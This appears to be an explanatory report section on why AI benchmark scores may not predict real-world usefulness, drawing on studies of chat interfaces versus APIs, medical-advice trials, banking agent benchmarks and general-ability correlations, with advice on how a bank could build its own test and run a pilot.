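Evaluators usually send benchmark questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program exchange text with a model directly. Most people instead use a chat product, which may add hidden instructions, search tools, filters and memory. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether API scores hold in chat products.

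Wang and colleagues compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models on nine benchmarks. Six tested general knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers had cut these down to 858 informative items. The other three tested social bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and factual reliability. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent each question five times through chat and five times through the API. They submitted the chat and API versions within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time, and turned off memory and tools where they could.

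All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 on average. Their results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs on the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat window. Some score gaps were much larger, such as on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API.

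The order of the systems often changed too. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the chat window, 90.8% to 93.9%. The correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the factual reliability test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%.

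Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API. Adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat window, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This average ignores the direction of each gap, which is why it exceeds 3.4.) Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy.

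The companies don't reveal which model answers in a chat window, so the chat window and the API may sometimes have led to different models. The cause of the gap is therefore hard to identify, but a customer choosing a chat product from its API score faces the same problem whatever the cause. The study also used benchmark questions in fresh chats, and the gaps might be larger or smaller in longer conversations with memory and tools switched on.

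Unlike these researchers, the bank runs its own model and app, so it can send the test questions through the complete service, including its instructions, document search and filters. It should do this for both versions, because a filter that blocks long replies, for example, could cancel a gain engineers measured when testing the model alone.

### What happens when people use the model

A benchmark scores the model's answer to a complete question directly, whereas in real use a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can go wrong in these steps.

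Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, gave 1,298 people in Britain up to two scenarios each. They asked what care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used search engines or trusted websites.

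The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o play the part of the patient in conversations with each model:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

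In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked some of the necessary information. Users also often left the models' correct suggestions out of their own answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

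Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The simulated patients did better than real people and named the right conditions in different scenarios.

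The trial is a limited guide to current products. It ran from August to October 2024, so newer models may do better, and the participants were imagining an illness rather than suffering from one. An answer also counted as correct if any condition it named was relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so this scoring would favour the models tested alone if they listed more.

Newer models still appear to have some of these problems. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on messages from patients. Even with instructions that improved their performance, the models recognized only 33.5% of the cases in which they needed more information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 models on reports of patient safety incidents and found that a model's accuracy in classifying incidents does not reliably predict how well it seeks missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation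 Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests usually begin after someone has turned a vague worry into a clear question, which doctors normally do by taking a history.

Asking follow-up questions can recover some of the lost information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One let users lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions. Those four included the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions about 72% to 78% of the time, significantly more often than the user-led version. Accuracy was similar in a survey panel with a different mix of illnesses (72.6%, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users).

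This result is compatible with the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues scored the list the system produced, so their figures are more comparable to the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition than to the participants' final answers. Their study shows that a model can draw out the information it needs, but it doesn't show that people then act on its advice. They could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis.

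Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students knew enough medicine to describe a case and judge the replies, but most of the Oxford participants presumably did not. A model that helps the bank's trained staff might therefore do little for its customers, even if both groups ask about the same disputes.

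### Tools, records and the cost of errors

If the bank's model can act on accounts, a question-and-answer test leaves out much of its job. Some newer benchmarks come closer. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) includes banking tasks in which a model serves simulated customers, finds the relevant policy and carries out several steps. *FraudBench* (2026) reuses this simulated bank and describes 698 internal documents and 17 tools for actions such as checking a caller's identity, filing a dispute and handing the conversation to a human.

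The scoring also differs from that of a multiple-choice test. In the banking tasks of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the model must leave the records in the correct state, or take the correct action, and also tell the customer every required fact. A model that files a dispute correctly but does not mention a required deadline gets no credit. *Bank-World* (2026) also checks for cases where the total balance is correct but the model paid the wrong person or skipped a required approval.

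These tests still rely on simulated customers or fixed workflows, and the Oxford trial shows that simulated users can be easier to help than real ones. The tests also use their own policies and products rather than the bank's. But they could expose faults that the bank's multiple-choice test would never detect, such as a model disclosing an account balance before checking who is asking.

An accuracy score treats every error alike. To take account of their different costs, the bank can compute

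expected cost per request = sum over request types of (share × error rate × cost of an error).

Suppose a wrong answer to a simple question costs $1 in staff time and a wrong answer about a dispute costs $20. Even at the benchmark's 80/20 mix, errors would cost $2.92 per request with the tuned version and $2.58 with the untuned version. The tuned version gives more correct answers overall, but its errors cost more because it gets more disputes wrong.

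Some errors are too serious for average harm to be a sensible guide. Under Kaur's rule for deciding whether to release a model, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. A benchmark can help estimate those odds, but the developer has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

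### Failures that a single score can hide

Much of the evidence so far comes from medicine, but other fields have had similar problems. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system did well on some measure but fell short in practice. They sort the failures into three kinds: the measure did not capture what it was meant to (a failure of construct validity), a short-term result did not last, or a good average hid poor results for some groups.

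The last two kinds matter most for judging whether a test fits its use. For example, mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of a longer benefit. A widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients the algorithm rated as equally risky. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically enrolled for extra help, instead of 17.7%.

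The bank's 74% could hide a similar difference. If 80% of its customers write fluent English and the model answers them correctly 80% of the time, the model could be right only 50% of the time for everyone else and still score 74% overall.

The collection can't show how often a good benchmark score leads to a disappointing product, so it is more useful as a list of things to check. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they searched for or selected the cases, and the number of cases varies between 24 and 28 within the paper. Every case illustrates a failure. Several involve older systems, such as a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases, rather than generative AI. At least one, on AI-written summaries, infers harm from earlier research on memory instead of reporting a failed deployment.

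### The case for relying on general ability

Public benchmarks can still be useful even if none closely matches the bank's task. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a generally strong model will probably be good at the bank's task too.

The current evidence for this is strong. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including one on banking support. When Zhu held out each of these four in turn, an average of the other 11 scores predicted about 77% of the variation in the held-out scores.

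Earlier studies had similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models are better at almost everything, and in Zhu's data the main factor behind the scores closely followed release date. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no reduction. A bank choosing among models released in the same month would want to know how well the benchmarks agree after this trend is removed.

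The agreement may also be weakening as developers train models for particular skills. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so this is only weak evidence.

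A more basic limit is that these studies compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks and don't measure whether a model's users solved their problems. The Oxford trial, however, measured how people performed, and MedQA scores didn't predict their performance. But the trial included only three models, so it couldn't test whether much stronger models help people more.

A prediction that explains 77% of the variation between models still has a typical error of almost half the standard deviation between them. That is accurate enough to rule out weak models, and the bank could reasonably have used general benchmarks to choose its open-weight starting model. But a correlation across different models is little help in judging which of the bank's two similar versions handles disputes better.

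### Building a local test

The bank can compare the two versions on its own task by building a test from requests like those it expects. The best source is usually messages that customers have already sent, if they consented to this use and staff remove names and account numbers. Before launch, the bank will have only messages to human staff, and people may write differently to a machine. The bank can also ask staff who handle disputes to write more requests based on what they hear every day.

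Existing messages leave out people who never contact the bank online. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that users differ in their goals, expertise and cultural backgrounds, and that a system can affect people who never use it. For the bank, people affected in this way include joint account holders and shops whose charges customers dispute. The test should contain cases in which a reply could harm these people.

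The bank should then group the requests by type, language and length of conversation, and draw a random sample from each group. It can include extra examples of rare but costly requests, such as reports of fraud, because the formula for the score in use corrects the proportions afterwards. The sample should preserve customers' spelling mistakes and omissions, and include whole conversations where possible. If a customer's first message omits the date of a charge, the test should show whether the model asks for it.

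Experts should write the answer keys before they see any model's replies. For a dispute, the key could list the facts a good reply must contain, the questions the model should ask, the action it should take and anything it must not do. If two experts write keys separately, their disagreements will reveal ambiguous requests and unclear bank policies.

The Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is an example of such a test. It used 507 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 5,107 clinical scenarios and covering 12 areas of nursing. Panels of physicians rated open-ended answers from five models and from Kenyan clinicians without knowing who had written them. The 11 rating criteria included accuracy, safety and suitability for the local context.

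The bank should keep its test private and out of the tuning data. Engineers who choose training examples shouldn't see the test items, because they may unintentionally tune the model to them. The bank also needs to update the test as products, rules and fraud schemes change. It could replace a quarter of the items every few months and keep the rest, so that it can tell whether a change in score comes from the model or from the new items. After launch, real conversations with the model can replace the messages to human staff.

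Even a good local test measures only the model's answers, so the bank should compare the test scores with outcomes in a pilot. It could randomly assign consenting customers to the untuned version, the tuned version or human staff, with staff ready to step in if the model makes a serious mistake. It would then record how many customers solved their problem without phoning a branch, how many complained and how many errors staff had to correct. Mondal and Bhardwaj also recommend following results over time and reporting them separately for different groups.

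Such a pilot may find no benefit, or be too small to detect one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a separate trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, followed 9,691 patients whose clinicians worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model's help and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from a sizeable benefit to a slight harm. Because failures were rare, the estimate was imprecise even with thousands of patients. The bank can learn more from a smaller pilot if it measures a common outcome, such as whether a customer has to phone a branch.

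The pilot also shows how far the bank can trust its local test. If the tuned version scores higher on disputes but just as many customers with disputes phone, staff should read the conversations where the model's answer matched the answer key and the customer phoned anyway. The key may lack something customers need, or the answer may be correct but too hard to follow.
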